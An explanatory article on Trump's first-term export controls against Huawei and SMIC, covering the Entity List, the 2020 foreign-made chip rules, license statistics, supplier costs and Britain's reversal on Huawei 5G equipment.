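# Donald Trump's first-term technology contest with China: Huawei, the Entity List and chips

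## How the Entity List works and who was put on it in 2019

In 2019 and 2020, Donald Trump's first administration used export controls to cut Huawei and other Chinese technology companies off from American suppliers, and then from chips made abroad with American tools. It also pressed allied governments to keep Huawei out of their new mobile networks. The campaign began with telecommunications and expanded within months to supercomputers and artificial intelligence. Later American controls on AI chips use many of the same legal tools. The main tool in 2019 was the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that nobody may supply with American goods, software or technology without a license. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the list, and also writes and enforces export controls on civilian and dual-use goods.

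### Huawei and the American case against it

Ren Zhengfei, a former member of the engineer corps of China's People's Liberation Army, founded Huawei in Shenzhen in 1987. The company first imported telephone switches and later developed its own. By 2020 it had revenues of $138 billion and operated in more than 170 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Restrictions on Huawei Technologies* (2022). It was the world's largest maker of telecommunications network equipment and, as the BBC reported in *Trump says Huawei could be part of trade deal*, the second-largest maker of smartphones. A subsidiary, HiSilicon, designs chips for Huawei's products.

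Huawei also bought a great deal from the United States. Its November 2018 list of 92 core suppliers included 33 American companies, according to *Huawei and U.S. Law*, a legal analysis for Congress (Mulligan and Linebaugh 2021).

The American security case against Huawei was mainly about networks. In 2019 many countries were choosing suppliers for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, and Huawei was a leading candidate. Senior American officials argued that Beijing could force the company to hand over confidential information or open hidden "backdoors" in its equipment. Vice President Mike Pence said Chinese law gives the government access to any data Chinese companies collect. Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, said companies like Huawei had "no meaningful ability" to refuse the Communist Party's requests. Huawei denies that it builds backdoors for the Chinese government,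 and Mulligan and Linebaugh found that outside analysts had reached different conclusions about the security of its products. Even a clean record would not have refuted Pence and Ford, because their argument was about what Beijing could force Huawei to do.

Until 2019 Congress had mostly responded to this worry by limiting how federal money was spent. The defense acts for 2018 and 2019 restricted what agencies could buy from Huawei and what grant and loan recipients could do with federal funds. A company that received no federal money could keep trading with Huawei.

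### The ZTE precedent

A case against another Chinese equipment maker, ZTE, had given both governments an idea of what a supply ban could do. In March 2017 ZTE agreed to $892 million in penalties to settle charges that it had conspired to build telecommunications networks in Iran with American equipment and had shipped equipment to North Korea. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order, which bars a company from receiving American exports, but suspended it on condition of good conduct. ZTE then told the government that it had disciplined, or would discipline, the employees responsible, but it had paid them bonuses. BIS activated the order on April 15, 2018. These details come from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). Without American semiconductors, ZTE suspended its main operations within weeks.

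In *Tweets of May 13, 2018*, Trump (2018) wrote that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business fast". He explained, "Too many jobs in China lost." A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China "highly commends" the move. Fortune (2018) reported that it left "speechless" Kevin Wolf, who had launched the case as an assistant secretary of commerce under Barack Obama.

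The Commerce Department lifted the ban in July 2018, after ZTE had paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and replaced its entire board and senior leadership. ZTE also had to accept a compliance team answerable to the department and a new suspended denial order, both for ten years. These terms were severe, and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross defended them as protection for national security. But Trump had announced the rescue before the terms were agreed, and had presented it as a joint project with Xi.

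On August 13, 2018, Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act as part of the annual defense act. For years presidents had used emergency powers to continue the export rules made under a 1979 statute. The new act gave BIS a permanent legal basis for the rules. It also exempts export control rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take public comments, so BIS can put a company on the Entity List without public warning.

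### How a listing works

A denial order like ZTE's punishes a company for breaking the rules. A listing needs no violation at all, and works in several steps.

The Entity List covers only items "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Items subject to the EAR* (2019) defined these items to include everything in the United States, even goods passing through, and everything of American origin anywhere in the world. An American chip in a warehouse in Singapore is therefore still subject to the EAR, and a Singaporean trader needs a license to send it to a listed company.

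Foreign-made products can also be subject to the EAR. The de minimis rule covers products in which controlled American parts, software or technology exceed a set share of the value, which was 25 percent for sales to Huawei. A European company selling Huawei a $1,000 device would therefore need a license if the device contained $300 of controlled American components, but not if it contained $200. The foreign direct product rule covers some foreign goods made directly from American technology or software, though in 2019 it was still narrow.

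The End-User Review Committee, chaired by the Department of Commerce, decides who goes on the Entity List. Its other members are the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee adds a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove or modify an entry, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

The standard of proof is low compared with a court's, and the committee does not need a conviction. It must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organization has been involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them.

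Once a company is on the list, anyone who wants to send it an item subject to the EAR must apply to BIS for a license. Most of the exceptions that normally let exporters skip this step no longer apply. Each entry also includes a review policy for license applications. In 2019 this was usually a presumption of denial, meaning BIS would refuse unless there was a strong case for approval.

A listing restricts exports to a company without banning all business with it. In its *Huawei Entity List Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020), BIS confirmed that Americans could still import Huawei phones, pay Huawei for goods and receive payment for lawful shipments. But they needed a license to send a broken phone back to Huawei for repair, because that would be an export.

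### The Huawei listing of May 2019

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List, effective May 16, 2019. The affiliates were in 26 destinations, including Belgium and Vietnam, and about half, including HiSilicon, were in China. The listing required a license for all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. Only goods already on their way to a port on May 16 could go ahead under the old rules.

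In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), BIS cited an indictment in the Eastern District of New York to illustrate its finding against Huawei. Prosecutors there had charged Huawei with 13 counts, including violating American sanctions on Iran through the supply of banking and other financial services, and conspiring to obstruct the Treasury office that enforces those sanctions. BIS added the affiliates because it expected Huawei to use them to get around the listing. Despite the public argument about 5G, its explanation does not mention 5G networks, backdoors or espionage.

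The words "to illustrate" leave room for other evidence, and BIS later wrote that its information "included" the charges. But the indictment supplied the specific facts that the standard requires, while the argument about what Beijing might one day compel Huawei to do rested largely on inference. Citing the indictment also meant that the formal basis for cutting off Huawei was the same kind of accusation as the one against ZTE, which the administration had settled in return for money and supervision.

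Trump addressed the espionage worry in a separate measure, Executive Order 13873, which he signed on May 15, the day before the listing took effect. The order declared a national emergency over foreign threats to telecommunications supply chains. According to *Executive Order 13873 on Securing the ICT and Services Supply Chain*, a summary by the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, it empowers the Commerce Department to block Americans from buying or using communications technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary" where the technology poses a risk such as sabotage. The order deals with what Americans buy, whereas the Entity List restricts what they and others sell.

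An immediate cutoff would have hurt Huawei's customers as well, some of them American. Small rural carriers had bought its equipment because it was cheap, and in 2018 their trade association estimated that a limit on buying from Huawei and ZTE with federal subsidies would affect a quarter of its members. Four days after the listing BIS therefore issued a *Temporary General License* (2019), valid at first until August 19. It allowed four kinds of dealings with Huawei:

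- maintenance of existing networks, under contracts signed by May 16
- support and software updates for handsets already on the market by that date
- disclosure of security flaws in Huawei's products to the company
- joint work on 5G standards in recognized international bodies

An exporter who relied on the license had to write and keep a statement of how each shipment qualified. The license did not help Huawei make new products. BIS renewed it several times, then let it lapse in August 2020 but permanently kept versions of the last two categories.

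On August 19, 2019, BIS added 46 more Huawei affiliates, bringing the total to 114. It gave the same reason as for the first group, a significant risk that they would be involved in activities contrary to American interests.

### Supercomputers and Xinjiang

Two other listings of Chinese organizations that year rested on quite different grounds.

| In effect from | Added to the list | Stated ground | License policy |
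|---|---|---|---|
| May 16 | Huawei and 68 affiliates | Alleged breaches of Iran sanctions | Presumption of denial for all items |
| June 24 | Sugon and four other supercomputing organizations | Military uses of their computers, and ownership ties | Presumption of denial for all items |
| August 19 | 46 more Huawei affiliates | Risk from their ties to Huawei | Presumption of denial for all items |
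| October 9 | 20 Xinjiang police bodies and eight companies | Repression and surveillance of Muslim minorities | Case-by-case review for a few items, presumption of denial for the rest |

The June listing was the closest to a traditional military export control. It concerned exascale computers, which perform 10^18 calculations per second, a thousand times as many as the petascale systems of the day. The law firm Winston & Strawn, in *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List* (2019), linked such machines to work on nuclear weapons, encryption and missile defense. BIS named three leaders of China's exascale program in its Federal Register notice (2019): the National University of Defense Technology, Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. Sugon had publicly acknowledged various military users, and a research institute of the army's General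 Staff owned the Wuxi institute. The other three new names were Sugon's partners in chip development, one of which designed server processors. BIS listed them because of their ownership ties to Sugon, using the same theory of risk that it had applied to Huawei's affiliates.

The same notice gives one example of a listed organization getting around the restrictions. BIS had listed the National University of Defense Technology in 2015 for using American processors in supercomputers that the agency believed were used for nuclear simulations. The university then kept procuring items under another name and from four unlisted addresses. In 2019, BIS could only add the alias and the addresses to the entry.

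In October BIS shifted its grounds for listing from military power to human rights. *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) covers 28 organizations that BIS connected to "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang. The eight companies included the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and four companies known for artificial intelligence: SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and the voice recognition developer iFlytek. BIS cited only foreign policy interests, not a threat to national security. It promised case-by-case review for a handful of item codes and for certain consumer and medical goods that protect against chemical or biological agents. Chips and most other technology fell under the presumption of denial.

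The first prominent Chinese AI companies on the Entity List were put there because of how police used their products, and the rule contains no argument that American AI must stay ahead of China's. Ross said the listing would keep American technology from being used "to repress defenseless minority populations". Geng Shuang, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, called the accusations "made-up pretexts" for interference and described China's policies in Xinjiang as a fight against extremism and terrorism. Sophie Richardson of Human Rights Watch welcomed the measure as a significant response to gross violations. Radio Free Asia reported these reactions in *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* (2019) and noted that the announcement came days before trade talks in Washington.

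### Security measure or bargaining chip

The United States and China were in a trade war, and that coincidence of dates bore on critics' suspicion that Huawei was on the list as something to trade away rather than as a danger. Trump himself had done the most to create that suspicion. On May 23, a week after the listing, he called Huawei "very dangerous" from a security and military standpoint. In the same answer, published in full by the American Presidency Project, he said he could imagine the company "being possibly included in some form of" a trade deal. When a reporter asked how that would look, Trump replied, "It would look very good for us". Pham and Phillip (2019) observed for CNN, in *Trump suggests using Huawei as a bargaining chip in US-China trade deal*, that this appeared to run counter to Washington's hard line.

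Trump went further after meeting Xi at the G20 summit in Osaka on June 29. He announced that American companies could sell to Huawei as long as the equipment posed "no great national emergency problem". According to the White House transcript, he said the companies "were not exactly happy" about losing the business. The chipmaker Broadcom alone expected to lose $2 billion in sales. The two sides would leave Huawei's wider fate until the end of the trade talks. In a tweet that day, Trump (2019) added that he had acted at the request of both the technology companies and Xi. Beijing, which had accused Washington of "bullying" Huawei, was wary. CGTN reported in *Trump* (2019) that Wang Xiaolong, a foreign ministry envoy, said China would welcome the change if the Americans "can do what they have said".

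John Bolton, who was Trump's national security adviser at the time, later wrote in his 2020 memoir, *The Room Where It Happened*, that Trump treated Huawei as a bargaining chip in the trade negotiations despite the security threat Bolton saw in the company.

The administration replied that it could allow sales of harmless goods to Huawei and still guard against the company. Trump's tweet had limited the concession to products that would not affect national security, and in July Ross said the Commerce Department would license sales to Huawei "where there is no threat to U.S. national security". The argument has some merit, since an office chair and a network processor carry different risks, and licensing exists to distinguish between them. But the May rule had set a presumption of denial for every item subject to the EAR, and the administration softened its position after Trump met Xi, without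 any new finding about Huawei.

The departments were then less generous to Huawei than Trump's statements in Osaka had been. Huawei stayed on the list, and BIS added the 46 affiliates seven weeks after the summit. The Commerce Department confirmed its first licenses only in November, for goods it considered non-sensitive, including one to Microsoft for mass-market software. Judging by his own words, Trump was plainly willing to bargain over Huawei, but the evidence that he traded away a control is much weaker than in the case of ZTE.

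### The chips that the list did not reach

By late June 2019, while Trump was publicly offering suppliers relief, news outlets were reporting that American companies had already resumed some sales to Huawei through their foreign subsidiaries. These sales were legal. A chip that an American-owned factory makes in Asia is not of American origin, and the de minimis rule does not cover it if controlled American content makes up no more than a quarter of its value.

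The more important gap concerned the chips that Huawei designed itself. HiSilicon could design a processor with American software and then order it from a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, such as TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry might depend on American machines at many stages of production, but the finished chip could contain almost no American parts, so under the 2019 rules the foundry could generally ship it to Huawei without asking BIS. This gave Huawei a lawful way to obtain its most advanced chips for the first year of the listing. In May 2020 the Commerce Department complained that Huawei was defeating the purpose of the listing by having its chips made in "overseas foundries using U.S. equipment".

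## The 2020 rules on chips made abroad with American tools

The Commerce Department moved against HiSilicon's use of foreign foundries on May 15, 2020, a year after the first Huawei listing. Its announcement, *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, described a narrow measure against chips that Huawei designs with American software and has made abroad. Ross accused the company of having "stepped-up efforts to undermine" the 2019 restrictions by developing its own chips, though those efforts had been lawful. He also noted that Huawei's effort was "still dependent on U.S. technologies". This dependence let BIS regulate the chips through the American tools used to design and make them.

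### The May rule

BIS wrote a special version of the foreign direct product rule for Huawei. The older version covered a foreign-made item only if it came directly from American technology or software controlled for national security reasons, was itself sensitive enough to be controlled, and was going to certain countries. An ordinary phone processor was not sensitive enough, so the older rule did not cover HiSilicon's main product.

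The new version works through a footnote. BIS added a "footnote 1" to the Entity List and attached it to the entries for Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates. Under the text in the Federal Register (2020), a foreign-made chip then needed an American license if the seller knew it was going to one of these footnote 1 entities and the chip met two tests:

- The foundry used equipment that is essential to production and is itself a direct product of listed American technology or software. Testing machines count, and so do machines built outside the United States.
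- Huawei or a listed affiliate had produced or developed the design.

The rule also covered the design itself if HiSilicon had created it with listed American software.

The share of American content in the chip no longer mattered. A single testing machine based on American technology could be enough to bring the chip under the EAR.

BIS let foundries deliver chips already in production on May 15 without a license until September 14. That gave Huawei four months to build up stocks. BIS later rejected a request to extend the deadline to November.

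The second test left a large gap because Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by foreign companies, even if they came from the same foundry and machines as HiSilicon's. An American company needed a license to sell Huawei a comparable American-made chip. The May rule therefore gave foreign chip designers an advantage over American ones.

### The August rule

BIS closed the gap on August 17. The new rule was meant to restrict Huawei's access to foreign chips to the same degree as its access to comparable American ones, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*. Ross said in an interview reported in Fox Business' *Trump administration limiting Huawei access to chips* that the May rule had led Huawei to "evasive measures", adding, "They were going through third parties." In *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates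 to the Entity List* (2020), BIS also cited the "uneven playing field" for sellers whose goods already needed licenses.

The August version dropped the requirement that the design be Huawei's. A chip from a plant that used the listed American technology now needed a license if a listed Huawei company took part in the deal as buyer, intermediary or end user. It also needed one if it would go into a part or product that Huawei made, bought or ordered, or would help to make or develop such a part or product. The rule therefore also covered a foreign company that bought a chip for a camera module and sold the module to Huawei, provided the chip's seller knew where the chip would end up.

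Chip companies had complained in public comments on the May rule that many chips combine several firms' work, which makes it hard to say whose design a chip is. One commenter proposed exempting chips that Huawei had not wholly or primarily developed. BIS instead made the designer irrelevant in its August rule. It also refused an industry association's request to exempt older generations of chips, on the ground that the government needed to review every transaction. The law firm Covington took the August rule as a sign that the administration had found the May version too weak. In *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology Abroad* (2020), the firm expected license requirements for "a very broad range" of foreign-made chips.

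BIS made one concession by promising case-by-case review of license applications for foreign-made items that could support only telecommunications technology below the 5G level, such as 4G. Other applications still faced a presumption of denial. BIS had left the public argument about 5G out of its explanation of the 2019 listing, but now an item's ability to support 5G became a criterion for licenses.

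The same rule added 38 Huawei affiliates to the Entity List, bringing the total to 153. Of the new names, 22 were cloud computing units, in cities including Beijing and Buenos Aires, and 12 were "OpenLab" sites. BIS gave the same reason it had given for listing the earlier affiliates.

BIS also ended the temporary general license for maintaining existing networks and phones. All 13 companies and trade associations that had commented wanted to keep it, and some warned of harm to customers in rural America. BIS replied that it had only ever meant the license to give Huawei's customers time to find other suppliers.

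### Two chips at three dates

The effect of the changes is easiest to see in a hypothetical example of two phone chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan for delivery to Huawei. HiSilicon designs one, and the other is a standard product of MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. TSMC makes both with American equipment, but they contain little or no American content, and neither is sensitive enough for the older foreign direct product rule to apply.

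| Date | HiSilicon processor | MediaTek standard chip |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 15, 2020 | No license needed. Neither the de minimis rule nor the older foreign direct product rule covers it. | No license needed, for the same reasons. |
| From May 15 | License needed, because TSMC uses American equipment and the design is Huawei's. Chips already in production are exempt until September 14. | No license needed. TSMC uses American equipment, but the design is MediaTek's. |
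| From August 17 | License needed, because TSMC uses American equipment and a Huawei company is the buyer. | License needed, because TSMC uses American equipment and Huawei is the buyer. Chips already in production are exempt until September 14. |

MediaTek could keep selling the same chip to other phone makers without a license, as long as Huawei had no part in the deal. If it applied for a license to supply Huawei, BIS would review a 5G chip under the presumption of denial and a chip limited to 4G case by case. From 2022, BIS used the same kind of control, based on the tools and the customer, against other Chinese companies.

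### The SMIC listing

Huawei's obvious alternative to TSMC was a Chinese foundry, and the largest was Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). The August rule covered deliveries within China, so it also applied to SMIC. In December 2020 BIS also restricted SMIC's own purchases.

The listing of SMIC and ten related companies took effect on December 18. In its notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology is supposed to serve the armed forces, and evidence that SMIC had dealt with "entities of concern" in the military industry. A Commerce official told reporters that the department had "hard evidence" that SMIC's customers were using its chips to support the Chinese military. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC*, the department had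 talked with SMIC for months without finding a solution. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the listing "oppression of foreign companies" and said it would harm businesses in both countries.

Sending SMIC any item subject to the EAR now required a license. The presumption of denial applied only to items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10 nanometers and below, such as machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Applications for all other items got case-by-case review. Chipmakers use nanometer figures to label generations of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations that fit more transistors into the same area.

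A Commerce official acknowledged that SMIC was then mostly making older kinds of chips and called the limit a "forward-looking technology redline". The official said SMIC would "certainly" need an American tool to produce at 10 nanometers or below, so BIS could stop it before it reached that level.

Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, and Marco Rubio, then a senator, thought the wording defeated this purpose. In a letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2020) three days after the listing took effect, they pointed out that very few tools work for only one generation of chips. Citing public comments by TSMC, they said a foundry can reuse nearly 95 percent of tools from older generations. An etching machine that can make both 28-nanometer and 7-nanometer chips, for example, is not "uniquely required" for the newer ones. They asked BIS to replace that phrase with "capable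 of producing", to raise the threshold to 16 nanometers, and to extend the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment for SMIC. They expected that without this extension, suppliers would reorganize production so that their machines fell outside the EAR.

Their claim that nearly all sales could continue "without restriction" went too far, since sellers still had to apply and BIS could refuse. But if most of the tools for advanced chips were also used for older ones, the limit depended on how strictly officials handled individual applications. Ward, Townsend and Lo (2021) also raised doubts in *U.S. Government Sanctions Chinese and Russian Entities*, noting that SMIC might already own much of the technology in question. In February 2022, after Trump had left office, Republican senators Bill Hagerty and Tom Cotton were still asking the Commerce Department to close the SMIC "loophole"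 (Euronews, 2022).

### Huawei's losses and the licenses its suppliers received

The 2020 rules hurt Huawei quickly. TSMC announced in July that it had taken no new orders from the company since May 15 and did not plan to ship to it after September 14. The rules also hurt Huawei's network business, as doubts about its future chip supply led the British government to reverse its policy on the company's 5G equipment.

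Huawei's phone business suffered most. The company had overtaken Samsung and Apple in the global smartphone market that summer. In November it sold Honor, its brand of cheaper phones, to a group of dealers and a state-backed company from Shenzhen. Under its new owners, Honor was not on the Entity List and could again buy chips made with American technology. Huawei's total revenue grew slightly in 2020, to 891 billion yuan, but fell by almost 29 percent in 2021, to 637 billion. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, expected phone revenue alone to drop by at least $30 billion to $40 billion in 2021, according to the Deccan Herald. Some of the decline came from losing Honor's revenue, though Huawei had sold the brand largely because it could not get enough chips.

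Huawei's American suppliers meanwhile continued to receive licenses. In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released Commerce Department figures for November 9, 2020 to April 20, 2021. The table combines figures from Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021) and Freifeld and Alper's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* (2021).

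| | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses approved | 113 | 188 |
| Value of approved licenses | $61 billion | almost $42 billion |
| Approved licenses for non-sensitive goods | 80 | 121 |
| Applications denied | 2 | 1 |
| Applications returned without action | 48 | 17 |

Rubio blamed President Joe Biden for the approvals. But Trump was president for the first ten weeks of the period, and the Commerce Department said it was still applying policies that Trump's administration had written. Freifeld and Alper wrote that his administration had already approved $87 billion in licenses for Huawei's suppliers after the listing. This sum may overlap with the $61 billion.

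The licensed amounts overstate actual trade because a license permits a sale but does not require one. The Commerce Department said only about half of all licenses are used, and most remain valid for four years. The high approval rates are weak evidence of leniency, because companies have little reason to apply when they expect a refusal. The law firm Foley Hoag made a similar point in *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*.

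Even so, two denials in more than five months are fewer than most readers would expect from a "presumption of denial." A former Trump official defended the results, saying the policy had succeeded in its aim of keeping leading-edge technology from both companies without needlessly hurting other American exports. That describes a selective control on advanced technology, milder than the near-total cutoff the 2019 listing seemed to promise. The SMIC figures also lend some support to McCaul and Rubio, since BIS approved 67 licenses for goods outside the non-sensitive group and denied only one application.

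### What the controls cost American suppliers

Licenses did not spare American companies from losses. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) estimated these losses in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report. They collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese organizations to the Entity List and two related lists, then used a database of business relationships to find those organizations' American suppliers.

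The share-price analysis covered 156 suppliers and 250 events between 2010 and 2022. It compared each supplier's returns around a listing with those predicted by a standard stock-market model. Over the 20 days after the announcement, the shares fell by an average of 2.5 percent relative to the prediction. This came to an average of $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion for all 156.

They also followed suppliers' business from three years before a listing to three years after it. The comparison group consisted of companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but had no listed customers. Relative to that group:

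- revenue fell by 8.6 percent and employment by 6.6 percent
- operating profit fell by an amount equal to a quarter of its average
- suppliers also ended more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, possibly for fear that these would resell the goods
- suppliers did not make up for the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries

The listed Chinese companies adapted more easily. They formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more revenue.

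The trade-war tariffs are unlikely to explain the losses, since they also affected exporters in the comparison group. But the results are averages across many listings and do not isolate the cost of the Huawei or SMIC measures. The $130 billion loss also may not have been lasting. Three of the four researchers, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, reported in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* (2025) that the suppliers' share prices later recovered. They suggested that selling pressure had eased or that investors had come to demand higher returns for holding the shares.

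The study also puts no value on any gain in security, so it cannot show whether the controls were worth their cost. *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?*, a reply to Macchiavelli from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepted that controls reduce American sales. But it argued that America's position relative to its competitors matters more, and that the greater danger is foreign companies selling China what American ones may not. The study's finding about suppliers outside the United States suggests that this danger was real. The August 2020 rule was meant to reduce it in Huawei's case, but the study pools that rule with ordinary listings, so it cannot show whether the rule worked better.

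## The campaign to keep Huawei out of allies' 5G networks

Besides using export controls to restrict what Huawei could buy, the Trump administration asked allied governments to keep the company out of their 5G networks. Many had reasons to refuse. Huawei was already a large supplier in Europe, its equipment was cheap, and no American company made rival 5G base stations.

### What Washington asked for and threatened

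American officials began pressing allies in 2018 and took the campaign public in early 2019. They wanted a complete ban on Huawei equipment, covering radio masts as well as a network's central computers. In February 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said of countries that used the equipment, "we won't be able to share information with them". Officials also warned that the United States might limit its military presence in such countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies balk at Trump administration bid to block Chinese firm* (2019). In March Richard Grenell, the American ambassador in Berlin, sent a similar warning in a letter to Germany's economy minister.

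Trump made the campaign's message less clear. On the day of Pompeo's remark, he tweeted that America should win by competing, not by "blocking out" more advanced technology, the Los Angeles Times reported. Officials denied that the campaign was meant to create leverage in the trade talks, but within months Trump was talking publicly about including Huawei in a trade deal.

The administration did not publish proof that Huawei had spied on a customer for Beijing. In February 2020 it claimed that Huawei could access communications through access points reserved for police and intelligence agencies (Meyer 2020, *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, Fortune). Having this access would not prove that Huawei had used it, and the company's founder, Ren Zhengfei, denied that Huawei would help Beijing steal customers' data.

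Washington replied with the argument about Chinese law that Pence and Ford had made, and the State Department repeated it in *Expanded Clean Network initiative safeguards data* (2020). A country keeps a 5G network for many years, and the supplier keeps sending updates, so a supplier's clean record in 2019 is little assurance of its conduct in 2027. This is a fair answer to the demand for proof, but it left allies to decide whether they could contain the risk or had to exclude Huawei.

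### Whether a supplier can be kept at the edge

A mobile network has an edge and a core. The edge, or access network, consists of the masts, antennas and base stations that exchange radio signals with phones. The core's systems check users' identities, route traffic and store subscriber data. Operators of 4G networks keep the two apart, so supplying base stations does not give a company access to the core.

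British officials thought they could preserve this separation in 5G. They did not trust Huawei either. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber agency, called Huawei a "high risk vendor" in its advice to operators. The NCSC (2020) noted that China could use its National Intelligence Law of 2017 to order the company to harm Britain, that the Chinese state carried out cyberattacks on the country, and that Huawei's engineering was poor. Since 2010 a center in Banbury, owned by Huawei but directed by British officials, had examined the company's products. Its oversight board reported in 2019 that Huawei had made "no material progress" on faults identified the year before. British officials responded by assuming that attackers would sometimes get in and limiting the damage they could do.

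American officials considered an untrusted supplier a risk in any part of a 5G network. Simeon Gilding, who had worked on the problem at the Australian Signals Directorate, an electronic intelligence agency, made the technical case in The Strategist's *Editors' picks for 2020* (2020). In 5G, software in a shared cloud does the work of specialized core equipment. A mature network has to run sensitive functions close to the customer to respond quickly, and it moves them to wherever they run most efficiently to save money. Gilding concluded that the network's core and edge would therefore merge. His team had drawn up pages of safeguards but found no set that would stop a hostile state from working through a supplier.

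*5G Cyber Security*, a paper from the London defense think tank RUSI, reached the opposite conclusion, that core and edge functions remain technically distinct in 5G. Some of the disagreement was about timing, because Gilding was arguing about what 5G networks would become and conceded that many then sold as 5G had only added new radios at the edge. The NCSC had also defined the core by function, so its ban would still apply if a core function moved to a new location. That helps only if operators can track where each function runs, and Gilding doubted they could.

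His argument about service outages does not depend on the two merging. Encryption can protect data that passes through a hostile base station, but whoever controls the base station can still switch it off. Britain's main protection against this was to limit how many base stations Huawei supplied.

### Britain admits Huawei, then bans it

On January 28, 2020, Boris Johnson's government decided to let Huawei supply the edge of British 5G networks. The conditions were strict:

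- no Huawei equipment in the core, or near sites important to national security
- at most 35 percent of a network's 5G traffic and 35 percent of its base stations
- no second high-risk vendor in the same network
- a plan for managing the risks, designed and overseen by the NCSC

The cap limited exposure to China without leaving operators dependent on very few suppliers, as a ban would have done. Huawei said it was "reassured", but Trump made an angry phone call to Johnson. Washington also worried that other countries would copy the decision, although Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, warned them in a blog post that the British model "isn't easily replicated" (Seal and Morales, 2020, *U.K. refuses to ban Huawei from its 5G mobile networks*).

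Then, on May 15, the Commerce Department restricted Huawei's access to chips that foreign foundries make with American tools. The NCSC explained in a published analysis why this changed its advice. It had considered the 2019 listing manageable, because Huawei had stockpiled parts and replaced many American components with its own designs. The new rule blocked the production of those designs. The agency saw four possible outcomes:

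- Huawei could break the American rule, which it said it would not do and Britain would not accept.
- It could redesign its equipment around other companies' standard chips. The NCSC doubted that Huawei could do this safely, and expected that Washington could easily block those chips too.
- It could have chips made without American technology, a "truly Herculean" task that would normally take decades. British inspectors would then face equipment made with tools they had never seen.
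- Washington could relent, which the agency thought unlikely.

The NCSC was right about the standard chips, which BIS restricted in August. The May rule also threatened the inspections. The Banbury center belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the Entity List, so Huawei might need an American license to send the center equipment and designs to examine.

On July 14, 2020, the UK government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after December 31 and ordered them to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) attributed the decision to the American sanctions. Oliver Dowden, the responsible minister, said the purchase ban would delay the country's 5G rollout by a year, according to the BBC's *Huawei 5G kit must be removed from UK by 2027*. He put the total delay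 at two to three years and the cost at up to $2.5 billion. Huawei said it was confident that the American rules would not have affected the security of its products in Britain.

### Why London changed its mind

The NCSC's detailed reasoning fits the timing of the decision but does not fully explain it. The government had said in January that it would keep the limits under review, and its experts had warned that further sanctions could change their assessment. The agency's revised advice still covered Huawei 5G equipment already in British networks and remaining stock that Huawei had not altered because of the rule. The agency told operators not to buy the altered equipment, but the government went further and ordered them to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by 2027.

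Politics probably accounts for much of the difference. In March, 38 Conservative members of parliament had voted against their own government over Huawei, cutting its majority from about 80 to 24. Relations with China then deteriorated over the pandemic and Beijing's crackdown in Hong Kong. *The United Kingdom Bans Huawei From 5G Networks* (2020), an article by Adam Segal for the Council on Foreign Relations, attributed the reversal to this deterioration as well as the chip rule. Days after the announcement, the Observer reported that British officials had privately told Huawei the ban was partly for "geopolitical" reasons. The report is compatible with the NCSC's account, since the chip rule was itself a form of American pressure, but it makes the official version, in which ministers simply followed technical advice, look incomplete.

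Threats alone had not persuaded Britain to exclude Huawei. Pompeo had raised intelligence sharing a year before London admitted the company, and Johnson still judged that he could keep both the equipment and the alliance. In *US campaign against Chinese vendors* (2020), published by the Berlin think tank MERICS, John Lee called the expanding export controls "the critical factor" in leading other countries to reconsider Huawei. The controls raised doubts about whether Huawei could deliver at all, and a government could act on those doubts without accepting Washington's claims about espionage. Lee's judgment fits the British case well, though the Hong Kong crisis came in the same months and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects. He also doubted that the method would keep working, because countries and companies hurt by such controls look for ways around them.

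### The Clean Network

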